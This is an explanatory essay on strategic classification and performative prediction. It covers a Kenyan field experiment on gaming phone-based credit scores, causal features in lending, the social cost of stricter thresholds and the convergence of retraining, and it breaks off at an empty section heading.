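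How good that result is depends on the population. Suppose the lender knows only that applicants will move at most some distance between 1.9 and 2.1 units. If qualified applicants start at 0.15 and unqualified ones at −0.15, a threshold of 2 works over the whole range, since the qualified need to move 1.85 and the unqualified 2.15. A lender that assumed they would move at most 1.9, and set its threshold there, would accept everyone if the true distance were 2.1. But if applicants start at 0.05 and −0.05, no threshold works at both ends of the range. The guarantee still holds but isn't very useful, and the lender needs better information about applicants' costs.

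### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya have a practical interest in knowing what users want and how they respond. Many offer small loans through phone apps that compute a credit score from how the applicant uses the phone. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) retell a news story about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

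For their own field experiment, they recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations ruled out actual loans, so the app made cash payments based on other predictions, such as whether the participant had a high income. Payments averaged between $3 and $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

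Each week the app offered participants a challenge. In control weeks it paid a flat amount, which showed how they used their phones without an incentive to change their behaviour. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how hard it was for participants to manipulate each behaviour. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, say, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly varied which prediction rule the app used and whether participants could see it.

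The model behind the cost estimates assumes that changing a behaviour by d costs a person ½cd², so each further step is harder than the one before. If a rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, the person's best response is to change it by β/c. The estimate of c was 0.035 for outgoing texts, so paying one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. The estimate for outgoing calls was 0.48, which implies only about two extra calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the average length of a person's calls was harder still.

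People also differed in gaming ability, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. These differences make predictions less accurate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain why in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. If everyone found gaming equally easy, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount, and the rule could subtract that shift. Participants would waste effort, but the predictions would stay accurate. When abilities differ, the number of texts reflects partly income and partly skill at gaming.

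The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. The alternative, which the researchers call strategy-robust, minimises the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the correct payment, x the person's natural behaviour and C⁻¹β the change that the weights β themselves would cause. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and 0.065 cents per incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents. It also dropped incoming texts and made a small deduction for evening texts, which were harder to change.

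The table compares the two over all the predicted characteristics. The error is the typical difference between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid, given their true characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast if participants see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Measured, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

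Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when shown, had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule. By this measure, anticipating people's responses removed 59% of the error added by showing them the rule.

The best-response model thus identified the better rule but greatly exaggerated the difference. It predicted that the robust rule would have an advantage of $3.76 when participants could see the rule, but the actual advantage was $0.51. Nearly all of the error came from the standard rule, which participants damaged much less than the model predicted. Perhaps a formula with three terms was harder to exploit than a payment for one behaviour. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was $0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income, explaining only about 3% of the variation.

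The model also had a setting for how much people were assumed to vary in their ability to game it. Björkegren and colleagues had no data on full prediction rules at the start of the final stage, so they chose a value large enough to make the robust rule noticeably different from the standard one. Some weeks later they checked the value against actual behaviour and kept it, except for one week when they tried another.

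### Can a system just ask?

Few lenders can pay hundreds of people to send unnecessary texts. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study tested a cheaper method by asking 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with those from the experiment, but were too low.

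In the online appendix to the later paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) use costs derived from a survey with hypothetical questions. The answers understated how much behaviours differ in how costly they are to change. An outgoing call was about 1.4 times as costly to change as an outgoing text according to the survey, but about 14 times as costly according to the experiment. Even so, when shown to participants, a rule for income built on the survey costs had a forecast error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule built on experimental costs. The survey costs thus gave about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs did. For intelligence, the survey costs did not improve the forecast, but hardly any improvement was possible.

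The researchers never tried the survey-based rule on participants, and the forecasts come from the same model that exaggerated the advantage of the robust rule. Still, the result for income suggests that a rough idea of which behaviours are easy to change may be enough to improve on a rule that ignores gaming. The theory of unknown costs would lead one to expect that the system needs to know more, but that theory describes yes-or-no decisions about people who may be clustered around a threshold. The Kenyan app made payments that varied smoothly with behaviour, so a small error in the costs led to a small error in the payment.

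### Users who misjudge the system or themselves

Users need to know the rule to make a best response. When the Kenyan app told people to use their phones like a high earner but didn't show them the rule, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates were imprecise. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction when the rule was hidden, whereas 75% went in the right direction when people could see it. People who couldn't see the rule changed their behaviour without working out how it worked, but this did the system little harm. The standard rule's error when hidden was close to the error forecast for no gaming.

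In other settings, mistaken beliefs can matter a great deal. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) developed a model of strategic classification in which users have noisy estimates of the decision rule. For example, the lender described earlier raised its threshold from 0 to 2 to put it out of reach of unqualified applicants. A qualified applicant who starts at 1 and believes the threshold is 1.9 will stop at 1.9, and the lender will reject her even though she made the effort to change. The stricter threshold works only if qualified applicants know exactly how far to go, and they are the only ones misclassified when people misjudge it.

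Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, consider systematic biases instead of random errors. They draw on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains, losses and risks. Their model adds three biases to the user's decision. Users count losses, including the effort of changing their data, 2.25 times as heavily as gains. They judge outcomes against a rough idea of where they stand, such as "around 70 to 80" for an exam mark of 73. And they distort probabilities, treating a chance p as if it were

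pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)^(1/a).

With the paper's default of a = 0.7, a 5% chance of acceptance feels like 11%, and an 80% chance feels like 68%.

Such biases can make a system's defence too strong or too weak. In the example of the lender with the threshold of 2, the defence is too strong even if the applicants' only bias is the extra weight they put on losses. A qualified applicant at 0.5 must spend 1.5 to gain 2, which would be worthwhile without the bias. To her the effort feels like 3.4, so she gives up, and the lender rejects her. Only applicants who start above about 1.1 would make the effort, and a threshold of 0.89 would have been right. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. In under-defence, people change their data more than the system expects. For example, an unqualified applicant who overestimates a small chance might spend more than the loan is worth and be accepted.

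Lv and colleagues simulated users on six datasets, including census records, credit files and spam. Classifiers trained for best-responding users lost 5.5 to 8.4 points of accuracy on biased ones. Training with the prospect-theory model improved accuracy on biased users by 9 to 13 points and came within about 3 points of the standard method on unbiased users. These gains are large partly because the simulated users have the same kinds of biases that the training method assumes. The experiment measures how much accuracy a system would lose by ignoring such biases if people had them, but it includes no observations of real people gaming a classifier. For evidence that real users depart substantially from best responses, Lv and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues.

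One observation from Kenya doesn't fit loss aversion easily. In some weeks the app started from a base payment and deducted money for each call or text, for example 3 shillings for every call received during working hours. If people weighed losses more heavily than gains, they should have responded more strongly to deductions than to rewards, but they responded less. The evidence is inconclusive, because it may be harder to stop other people from calling than to make more calls oneself.

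The system can also estimate the strength of each bias from data. Lv and colleagues propose to fit their model to pairs of records of the same person's data before and after she responds to a classifier. The Kenyan study had such pairs because it paid people for weeks in which nothing depended on how they used their phones. A lender whose applicants already know that their phone use affects their credit has no record of their natural behaviour. It would have to vary its rule at random and infer from people's responses what they would have done without the rule.

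## When does users' effort improve the real outcome, and when does it only fool the classifier?

The Kenyan app paid people to make calls and send texts, which didn't raise anyone's income. The corrected loss and the stricter threshold also treat the true label as fixed, so a user's effort can change only the prediction. This assumption is wrong in many settings. An applicant who earns more is more likely to repay, and a student who studies for an exam learns something. Effort that improves only the prediction is gaming, while effort that also improves the true outcome is improvement. The features a system rewards partly determine which of the two occurs, because users put their effort into those features.

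*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a real case of gaming in American credit scoring, known as "piggybacking". A company charges an applicant $1,000 to $2,000 to add her name to a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. She never receives a card, but the account's history enters her credit record. By one estimate, a single such account lifts 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment, although they are no more likely to repay. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse, it gave them less weight instead. Ignoring them would hardly have changed overall accuracy, but it would have made predictions significantly worse for applicants with two or fewer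 accounts of their own.

### One applicant and two lenders

Suppose an applicant earns $37,000 a year and would repay a loan only if she earned at least $40,000. Acceptance raises her utility by 2, as in the earlier examples. Working longer hours lowers it by 0.4 for each extra $1,000 of income, and getting added to a stranger's card account lowers it by 0.5. In the lenders' past data, people with an old card account repaid more often, because many had well-off parents who had added them to the account and also helped with missed payments. Income causes repayment, while card history is only correlated with it.

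The first lender accepts anyone who earns at least $40,000. The second gives one point for every $1,000 of income and four points for an old card account, and accepts anyone with at least 40 points.

| | Lender using income only | Lender using income and card history |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant does | Earns $3,000 more | Buys a place on a card account |
| Cost to her | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of acceptance minus cost | 0.8 | 1.5 |
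| What happens to the loan | She repays | She defaults |

The second lender loses money on her. If the harm to her from a default exceeds 0.7, she would have been better off with the first lender, even though that loan was harder to get.

### Dividing effort between studying and cheating

Good and bad effort can also raise the same feature, as studying and cheating both raise a test mark. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a user who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each feature increases with a weighted sum of her effort on those actions, with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and looks for a scoring rule that leads her to choose the actions the evaluator wants.

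In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, she cheats. If each mark makes up half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so she studies. If we ignore diminishing returns, studying is the best choice whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

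Kleinberg and Raghavan test whether such weights exist by asking if the student could get the same marks in less time by replacing the wanted effort with other kinds. To replace an hour of study, she would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, which is more than the hour she saves. If studying added only 1 to each mark, the replacement would take 2/3 of an hour in total, so she would never study under any rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features induces the wanted effort exactly when no such time-saving replacement exists, and a fast algorithm finds the weights. More complicated rules can't induce any effort that a weighted sum can't, provided that higher marks never lower the grade.

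The teacher must know how much each action, including cheating, adds to each mark. The model assumes that students always want a higher score and know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions, where users want a reasonably high chance of passing, and to users who don't fully understand the classifier or what causes what.

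A rule can also steer people away from things that are good for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on tools that predict risk to children. If using food stamps or public housing raises a family's risk score, the family may avoid help it needs.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

A software company might notice that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Perhaps contributing makes people better engineers, or perhaps good engineers simply contribute more. If the company rewards contributions when it hires, applicants will make more of them in either case, but only in the first case will their skill improve. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this example to define improvement as

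I(f) = E[Y after users respond to classifier f] − E[Y],

where Y is the true outcome. A classifier induces improvement if I(f) is positive, and otherwise it induces gaming. The quantity is like the effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

They then prove that nobody can reliably design classifiers that induce improvement (a positive I(f)) without causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could take any data and any costs of changing features, and either return such a classifier or report that none exists. It could then be used to find the unknown direction of a direct causal link between two variables, such as contributions and skill. With skill as the outcome and costs set so that people can change only their contributions, the procedure would return a classifier if contributions affect skill, and report that none exists if skill affects contributions.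 Repeating this for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, the diagram of what affects what.

Observational data alone cannot in general determine those causal directions, so the procedure must have used causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first raises the second on average, which holds in a broad family of models but not in all. Miller and colleagues add that experiments can supply the missing knowledge. For example, the company could pay a random group of engineers to contribute and later compare their skill with that of the rest.

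Non-causal features can lead to improvement too. A score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but a company that hires on it will encourage people to practise if practising is the easiest way to raise the score. In a mathematical example, Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature leads to improvement whenever changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone.

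*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that users often change an observed feature through something the system doesn't observe, so calling the feature itself causal or non-causal can be meaningless. For example, a loan applicant can raise her stated income by working longer hours or by exaggerating. A lender that wants to reward only real income has to verify the income applicants state.

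### A lender that uses only causal features

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption that the true outcome stays fixed, so the learner has to anticipate both how users change their features and how those changes affect the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, by António Góis, Sophia Günlük and colleagues, examines when such a learner should use only causal features. In its causal graph, the causal feature (income, in the paper's lending example) affects the outcome, and a hidden factor (socioeconomic status) affects both the outcome and a correlated feature (education).

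The ambiguous region is the range of cases where the hidden factor can decide the outcome. In the example of the two lenders, suppose that applicants whose families help them can repay on $36,000, while the others need $40,000. Everyone above $40,000 repays and nobody below $36,000 does. The ambiguous region lies in between, where repayment depends on help that the lender can't see.

A lender that requires an income of $40,000 makes no errors once applicants respond to the rule, even though it would reject some people with family help who would have repaid at their current income. Crossing the whole region costs at most 1.6, which is less than the loan is worth, so everyone in it raises their income to $40,000 and then repays. Applicants who start lower either do the same or stay where they are and are correctly rejected. Góis and colleagues prove a more general result. If the cost of a change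 is the distance moved, and moving the causal features in the right direction never makes the outcome worse, then some classifier that uses only causal features has zero error once crossing the region at its widest point is worth the cost to users.

The classifier also stays correct if users are willing to put in more effort than the lender expected, because the extra effort that gets an applicant accepted also makes her able to repay. When the label was fixed, even slightly underestimating users' willingness could let in every unqualified applicant.

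In a numerical example from the paper, income is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Half the applicants repay if their income is at least 0, and the other half, who have the hidden advantage, repay if it is at least −0.5. Acceptance is worth 0.5, just enough to make it worthwhile to cross the ambiguous region from −0.5 to 0. A rule that accepts incomes of 0 or more therefore accepts 75% of applicants once they have responded, and all of them repay. The straight-line rule that best fits the data from before anyone responded also gives credit for the correlated feature. It accepts about 87% of applicants, but 16% of all applicants receive loans they won't repay, because a high value of the correlated feature can get them accepted with an income too low for them to repay.

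The theorem guarantees the causal rule only when applicants can cross the whole region. In this example, the causal rule remains the best straight-line rule as long as acceptance is worth at least a third. If acceptance is worth less, too many people with the hidden advantage can't reach the threshold, and a rule that uses the correlated feature makes fewer mistakes.

### When the hidden factor matters everywhere

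If the hidden factor affects everyone's chance of repaying, whatever their income, there is no safe region for users to move to. Góis and colleagues analyse this case with cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident mistakes heavily. They split the loss after users respond into three parts:

- the randomness that would remain even if the lender could see the hidden factor
- information error, from not seeing the hidden factor
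- transfer error, from using a relationship learned before users responded that no longer holds.

A causal classifier has no transfer error, because users who change their income do not change how income affects repayment. Its information error is at most the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the hidden factor, which is 0.69 for a factor as uncertain as a coin toss. A classifier that also uses the correlated feature typically starts with a smaller information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit. If applicants raise their predicted repayment chance to 99% by changing that feature and then default, each adds 4.6 to the total loss, or 6.9 if the prediction was 99.9%.

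In simulations, classifiers that used the correlated feature did much worse than causal ones when that feature was easier to change, and slightly better when income, the causal feature, was easier. A lender that doesn't know which feature is easier to change therefore risks less by relying on the causal one.

### When users gain from a stricter rule

Góis and colleagues also compare a lender that ignores users' responses with one that anticipates them. If users care only about being accepted and how much effort it takes, and the lender cares only about accuracy, users are worse off with the lender that anticipates their responses. It sets a stricter rule, so fewer users are accepted, and those who still have to change their data to be accepted must put in more effort.

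The result can reverse if a loan that ends in default also harms the borrower, for example because she loses her home. Let h be that harm, v the value of acceptance, and C the average extra cost of effort under the stricter rule. Let R be the share of users who used to default and now improve and repay, S the share who used to default and are now rejected, and L the share who used to repay and are now rejected. Users gain on average if

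h > (C + v(L + S)) / (R + S).

The numerator is what users lose in effort and acceptances, and the denominator is the share who no longer default. In the numerical example, users are better off once the harm from a default reaches about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 benefit of acceptance. The population as a whole can therefore prefer the stricter lender even when borrowers who default do slightly better than if they had been rejected.

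All of this evidence comes from synthetic data. One check used applicants' incomes and ages from a real credit dataset, but the researchers generated the hidden factor, the repayments and the applicants' responses. They had to, because they needed to know what would have happened to the same person under different choices, and no real dataset records that. The simulations confirm that the theorems work as intended, but they don't show how many real borrowers would raise their income to meet a stricter rule and how many would give up.

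### Choosing features before deployment

A lender may have to choose its features before seeing how anyone responds, and may not be able to retrain repeatedly. Kühne and colleagues compare predictors in advance for this situation. In their setting, the system knows which features users can change and how the variables affect one another, but it need not know how hard each change is for users. A user then changes some of those features to suit her own goals.

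Predicting from only the direct causes of an outcome is safe, but it can waste information. For example, a blood test result is an effect of a disease, but it remains a reliable sign because a patient can't easily alter it. The "stable blanket" is a set of features that includes the direct causes, effects like this one, and those effects' other causes. It leaves out any effect that users can manipulate and whatever follows from it. Kühne and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on this set is never less accurate than the best one based on direct causes alone, provided that users either want the largest possible error or, like loan applicants, want a high prediction and must spend effort or money to get it. For users with other goals, the predictor based on direct causes can be more accurate. The proof also doesn't identify the best predictor overall.

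A test of the idea used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several sensors. An algorithm played the user and chose among up to 49 settings to make the average prediction as low as possible. It strongly influenced only the predictor that used every variable, which also had the largest error when the algorithm had many settings to choose from. A partial causal graph published for the device suggested using only the lamp's colour settings, but the sensor data contradicted that graph. A method that looked for relationships holding across several training environments also used two sensors and predicted better. So a system may find suitable features without a complete causal graph, at least in a physical device. The comparison measures only the system's accuracy, not whether users improve.

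### Who pays for a higher bar?

The second lender in the loan example could keep using card history and respond to piggybacking by requiring 44 points. The applicant on $37,000 would then have to buy the card account and also raise her income to $40,000, at a total cost of 1.7. She would repay the loan, but the 0.5 spent on the account would be wasted. An applicant on $41,000 without an old account would have repaid anyway, but she would now have to buy one too.

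*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that this kind of loss is unavoidable when effort cannot change the outcome. It assumes that reaching a profile with a higher estimated chance of repayment takes more effort, and that reaching one with a lower chance takes none. Every classifier then works like a threshold on that chance. If nobody changed their profile in response, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. Once people game the classifier, a lender can improve on the accuracy of the 50% threshold only by raising the threshold, which always increases the social burden on qualified people.

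Of the thresholds worth considering, the most accurate therefore also imposes the highest burden, and Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a lower one. For example, an organisation distributing disaster aid has to limit false claims, but the people who need its help may find it very hard to prove their need.

The burden falls unevenly for two reasons. Qualified members of one group may have features that make them look less qualified, as when an employer mistakes a non-native speaker's grammatical errors for carelessness. One group may also find it harder to change its features. If every change takes group B twice as much effort as group A and the groups are otherwise alike, B's burden is twice A's. A higher bar that raises A's burden from 0.5 to 1 then raises B's from 1 to 2, which doubles the gap between them.

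Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If each additional point has a fixed cost, the gap in burden between the two groups grows as the lender raises its threshold. The scores and repayments are real data, but the cost per point is an assumption.

These results seem to contradict those of Góis and colleagues, who find that a stricter rule can leave users better off, but the two papers differ in whether features affect the outcome. Milli and colleagues hold each person's label fixed, so effort never turns a bad borrower into a good one, and any effort by qualified people is wasted. Góis and colleagues let income affect repayment, so some of the effort leads to repayment. Milli and colleagues justify their assumption about costs by observing that paying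 back loans is harder than going bankrupt. Repaying rather than going bankrupt sounds like a difference in real outcomes, so a lender should ask whether treating the label as fixed is still accurate.

Even when features affect the outcome, users can gain on average while those who find change harder lose. Suppose an applicant on $37,000 has family help and would repay without any change, but each extra $1,000 takes her 0.8 units of effort because she cares for a child. Reaching $40,000 would take 2.4 units, more than the loan is worth to her, so she stays at $37,000 and the income-only lender wrongly rejects her. The guarantee of zero error was based on the assumption that leaving the ambiguous region was worth the effort for everyone in it.

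## What happens when predictions change the behaviour they predict?

Loan applicants change their data on purpose, but predictions can also change people's behaviour through the decisions an organisation bases on those predictions. For example, a gym with a flat monthly fee might predict how many times a week its members will come and schedule classes to match. Members come more often when there are more classes. If the gym predicts θ visits a week, members make 1 + 0.5θ visits on average. Both sides benefit from an accurate prediction, because empty classes waste money and overfull ones are unpleasant. But their interests are only partly aligned, because members value each visit, while the gym has to pay for staff and towels.

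Perdomo and colleagues describe such situations with a distribution map D, which gives the data D(θ) that result from using a model with parameters θ. The gym's model has a single parameter, its prediction. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, because changing them alters both the predictions and the behaviour. A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. In strategic classification, D(θ) consists of users' best responses, and a lender that raises its threshold by the right amount has found the performative optimum.

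Suppose the gym's loss is half the squared prediction error plus 0.2 for each visit. Random variation between members adds the same constant to every total, so the table omits it.

| Prediction | Average visits | Loss from prediction error | Cost of visits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.300 | 0.425 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.031 | 0.350 | 0.381 |
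| 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.020 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.008 | 0.375 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A gym that starts by predicting 0 observes an average of 1 visit, so it retrains and predicts 1. It then observes 1.5, predicts 1.5, observes 1.75, and so on until it settles at 2, the stable model, with a loss of 0.40. The performative optimum is 1.6, with a loss of 0.38. Predicting 1.6 instead of 2 adds 0.02 to the loss for prediction error, because members make 1.8 visits, but subtracts 0.04 because they make 0.2 fewer visits. The gym therefore gains by steering its members away from visits they value.

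Retraining moves the gym's prediction past the optimum and on to 2. Once the gym predicts 1.5, further retraining makes its predictions more accurate but raises its total loss from 0.381 to 0.40. Each round treats the number of visits as fixed, so it ignores how the prediction affects what the visits cost.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

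ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss curves upward, so its slope rises by at least γ for each unit increase in the parameters, and β is the most that the slope can change for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. When the parameters change by one unit, the resulting shift in the data changes the slope by at most βε, which moves the lowest point of the loss by at most βε/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before.

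For the gym, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 1, so the distance to the stable model halves every round. After eight rounds the prediction is within 0.01 of 2. If each predicted visit led to 1.5 actual ones instead of 0.5, the predictions would go 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep rising. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, no matter how weakly people react. A system can add curvature by penalising large parameters, though it then minimises a slightly different loss.

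The theorem assumes that people have finished reacting before the system retrains. If only half the gym's members adjust each week and the rest keep last week's habits, weekly retraining still settles at 2, but it closes a quarter of the remaining distance each time instead of half. Groups may also differ in how strongly they react. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model shared by many organisations and finds that retraining converges if weighted averages of their users' sensitivities are low enough, so a small group that reacts strongly need not prevent convergence.

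Neural networks usually violate the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a version of the theorem by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures sensitivity by the model's outputs rather than its parameters. The loss then needs to be convex only in the outputs, which is much easier to achieve.

When people react to a cutoff, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if the prediction is at least 50%. A low prediction causes a jam and a high one prevents it, so retraining alternates between predicting 0% and 100%, and no stable model exists. The performative optimum, which is the prediction with the lowest squared error after drivers react, is 50%, even though the bridge is then always clear.

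*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports two results on cases outside the theorem. Stable models still exist when people react more strongly than the theorem allows, provided that the sensitivity is finite. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding one is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game). Farina and Perdomo showed in the same year that a weaker kind of stability can always be achieved. If a learner's average regret over many rounds is small, then a random choice among all the models it used is approximately stable, however people react. For example, the app could switch between predictions just above and just below 50%, and the bridge would jam on half the days. No single prediction would have done noticeably better across all those days.

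### How good is a stable model?

If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum. If the gym's prediction for any member is never off by more than 1 visit, L is 1.2 and the bound is also 1.2. The actual distance is 0.4.

This guarantee is useful when people react weakly, but a stable model can be very bad when they react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when retraining converges to it. Suppose a shop chooses the size θ of a promotion and makes a profit of zθ − ½θ², where z is what it earns per unit of promotion. Larger promotions attract more attention, so z = 0.8θ. If the shop takes the latest z as given each time it chooses, it sets θ = z. Starting from 1, it cuts the promotion to 0.8 and then 0.64, while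 its profit falls from 0.30 to 0.19 and then 0.12, and both eventually approach zero. Any promotion above zero would make a profit, so the shop converges to its least profitable choice.

A system can check that a model is stable by retraining once on the data the model produces. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every other model. One method, by Lin and Zrnic, is to deploy a variety of models, fit a formula to people's reactions, and calculate the optimum from that formula. A gym that had seen 1.5 visits after predicting 1, and 1.75 after predicting 1.5, could fit a straight line to the two points and calculate that 1.6 is best. This would work only if people's reactions follow a straight line and people had finished reacting when the gym counted their visits.

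Little real data exists to test these methods. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, nobody seems to have built a distribution map by deploying one model after another and recording what happened. Most experiments add a simulated reaction to an ordinary dataset. The Kenyan phone study is a partial exception. Participants damaged a complete rule much less than the study's measurements of single behaviours implied, so a system that estimates ε from small trials could be wrong in the same way.

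### Learning or steering

A system can reduce its loss by learning to predict people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that suits it. To measure how much a firm can steer people, *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines the firm's performative power P as the largest average change in users' data that the firm could cause by switching to another model. If the gym now predicts 2 visits and could choose any prediction from 1.6 to 2.4, its power is 0.2 visits per member.

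A firm that simply trains on past data provably has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum. A firm with almost no power therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering. When power is substantial, the bound is too loose to estimate the gain. For the gym, the bound is 0.96, while the actual gain is 0.02. The gain depends heavily on how strongly people react. If each predicted visit led to 0.1 extra visits instead of 0.5, the gym would gain about 0.00025 from steering, an eightieth as much.

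A system designed only for accuracy can still reduce its error by steering users. Suppose the probability that a listener finishes a recommended song is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the system's prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 72.2% matches the actual probability and has an expected squared error of 0.2006. If the system predicts 75% instead, the actual probability rises to 72.5% and the error falls to 0.2000. The error falls because the higher prediction makes the listener's behaviour slightly more predictable, which outweighs the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities.

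Whether steering harms people depends on what the system is meant to achieve. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, some of these students graduate and the predictions about them turn out wrong, which is what the districts want. A district that judged the system by accuracy alone would count those wrong predictions against it.

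Alternatives limit a firm's power. In the earlier lending example, acceptance was worth 2 to each applicant, so the lender could raise its threshold from 0 to 2. If applicants can get something worth 1.5 elsewhere, they will spend at most 0.5 to qualify, and the lender's best threshold is only 0.5. Personalised decisions increase that power. A common threshold changes the behaviour of only those applicants close enough to reach it, while a separate rule for each applicant can push them all to the limit of what they are willing to spend.

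In the strongest result on competition, two lenders offer the same loan. Applicants go to whichever treats them better, and neither lender will use a rule that loses money. In a symmetric equilibrium, both lenders have zero performative power. Each already uses the lowest threshold that doesn't lose money, and if one raised its threshold, its applicants would go to the other lender instead of changing their data. Real customers switch less readily, so two competitors may not be enough to eliminate performative power.

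Competition also brings firms closer to the stable model. Suppose several gyms predict attendance for the same population and each influences an equal share of it. In equilibrium, two gyms would predict about 1.87 visits and ten would predict 1.98, compared with 1.6 for a monopoly. If the gyms colluded, they could return to 1.6.

### Measuring a firm's power

A regulator could measure performative power by changing something that users see and recording how much their behaviour changes. It would not have to define the market, count competitors or know what the firm is trying to maximise. Because performative power is the largest effect of any available change, the effect of a single change gives a lower bound.

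Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner derive such a bound from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. That study compared advertisements whose auction scores had placed them just above or just below the cutoff for the first position. Moving from the second position to the first added about one click for every 208 times the advertisement appeared. This is 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second position's average of 0.0233. Turning this into a bound on the search engine's power requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. The bound also doesn't measure whether the extra clicks harmed anyone.

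In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment without needing a search engine's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that made small random changes to how their search results were arranged, imitating updates to the search algorithm. The case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*. The method could also measure other services that people use through a browser, but it can test only changes to the display, and a firm may have other ways to steer users.

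### Forecasts that affect the event

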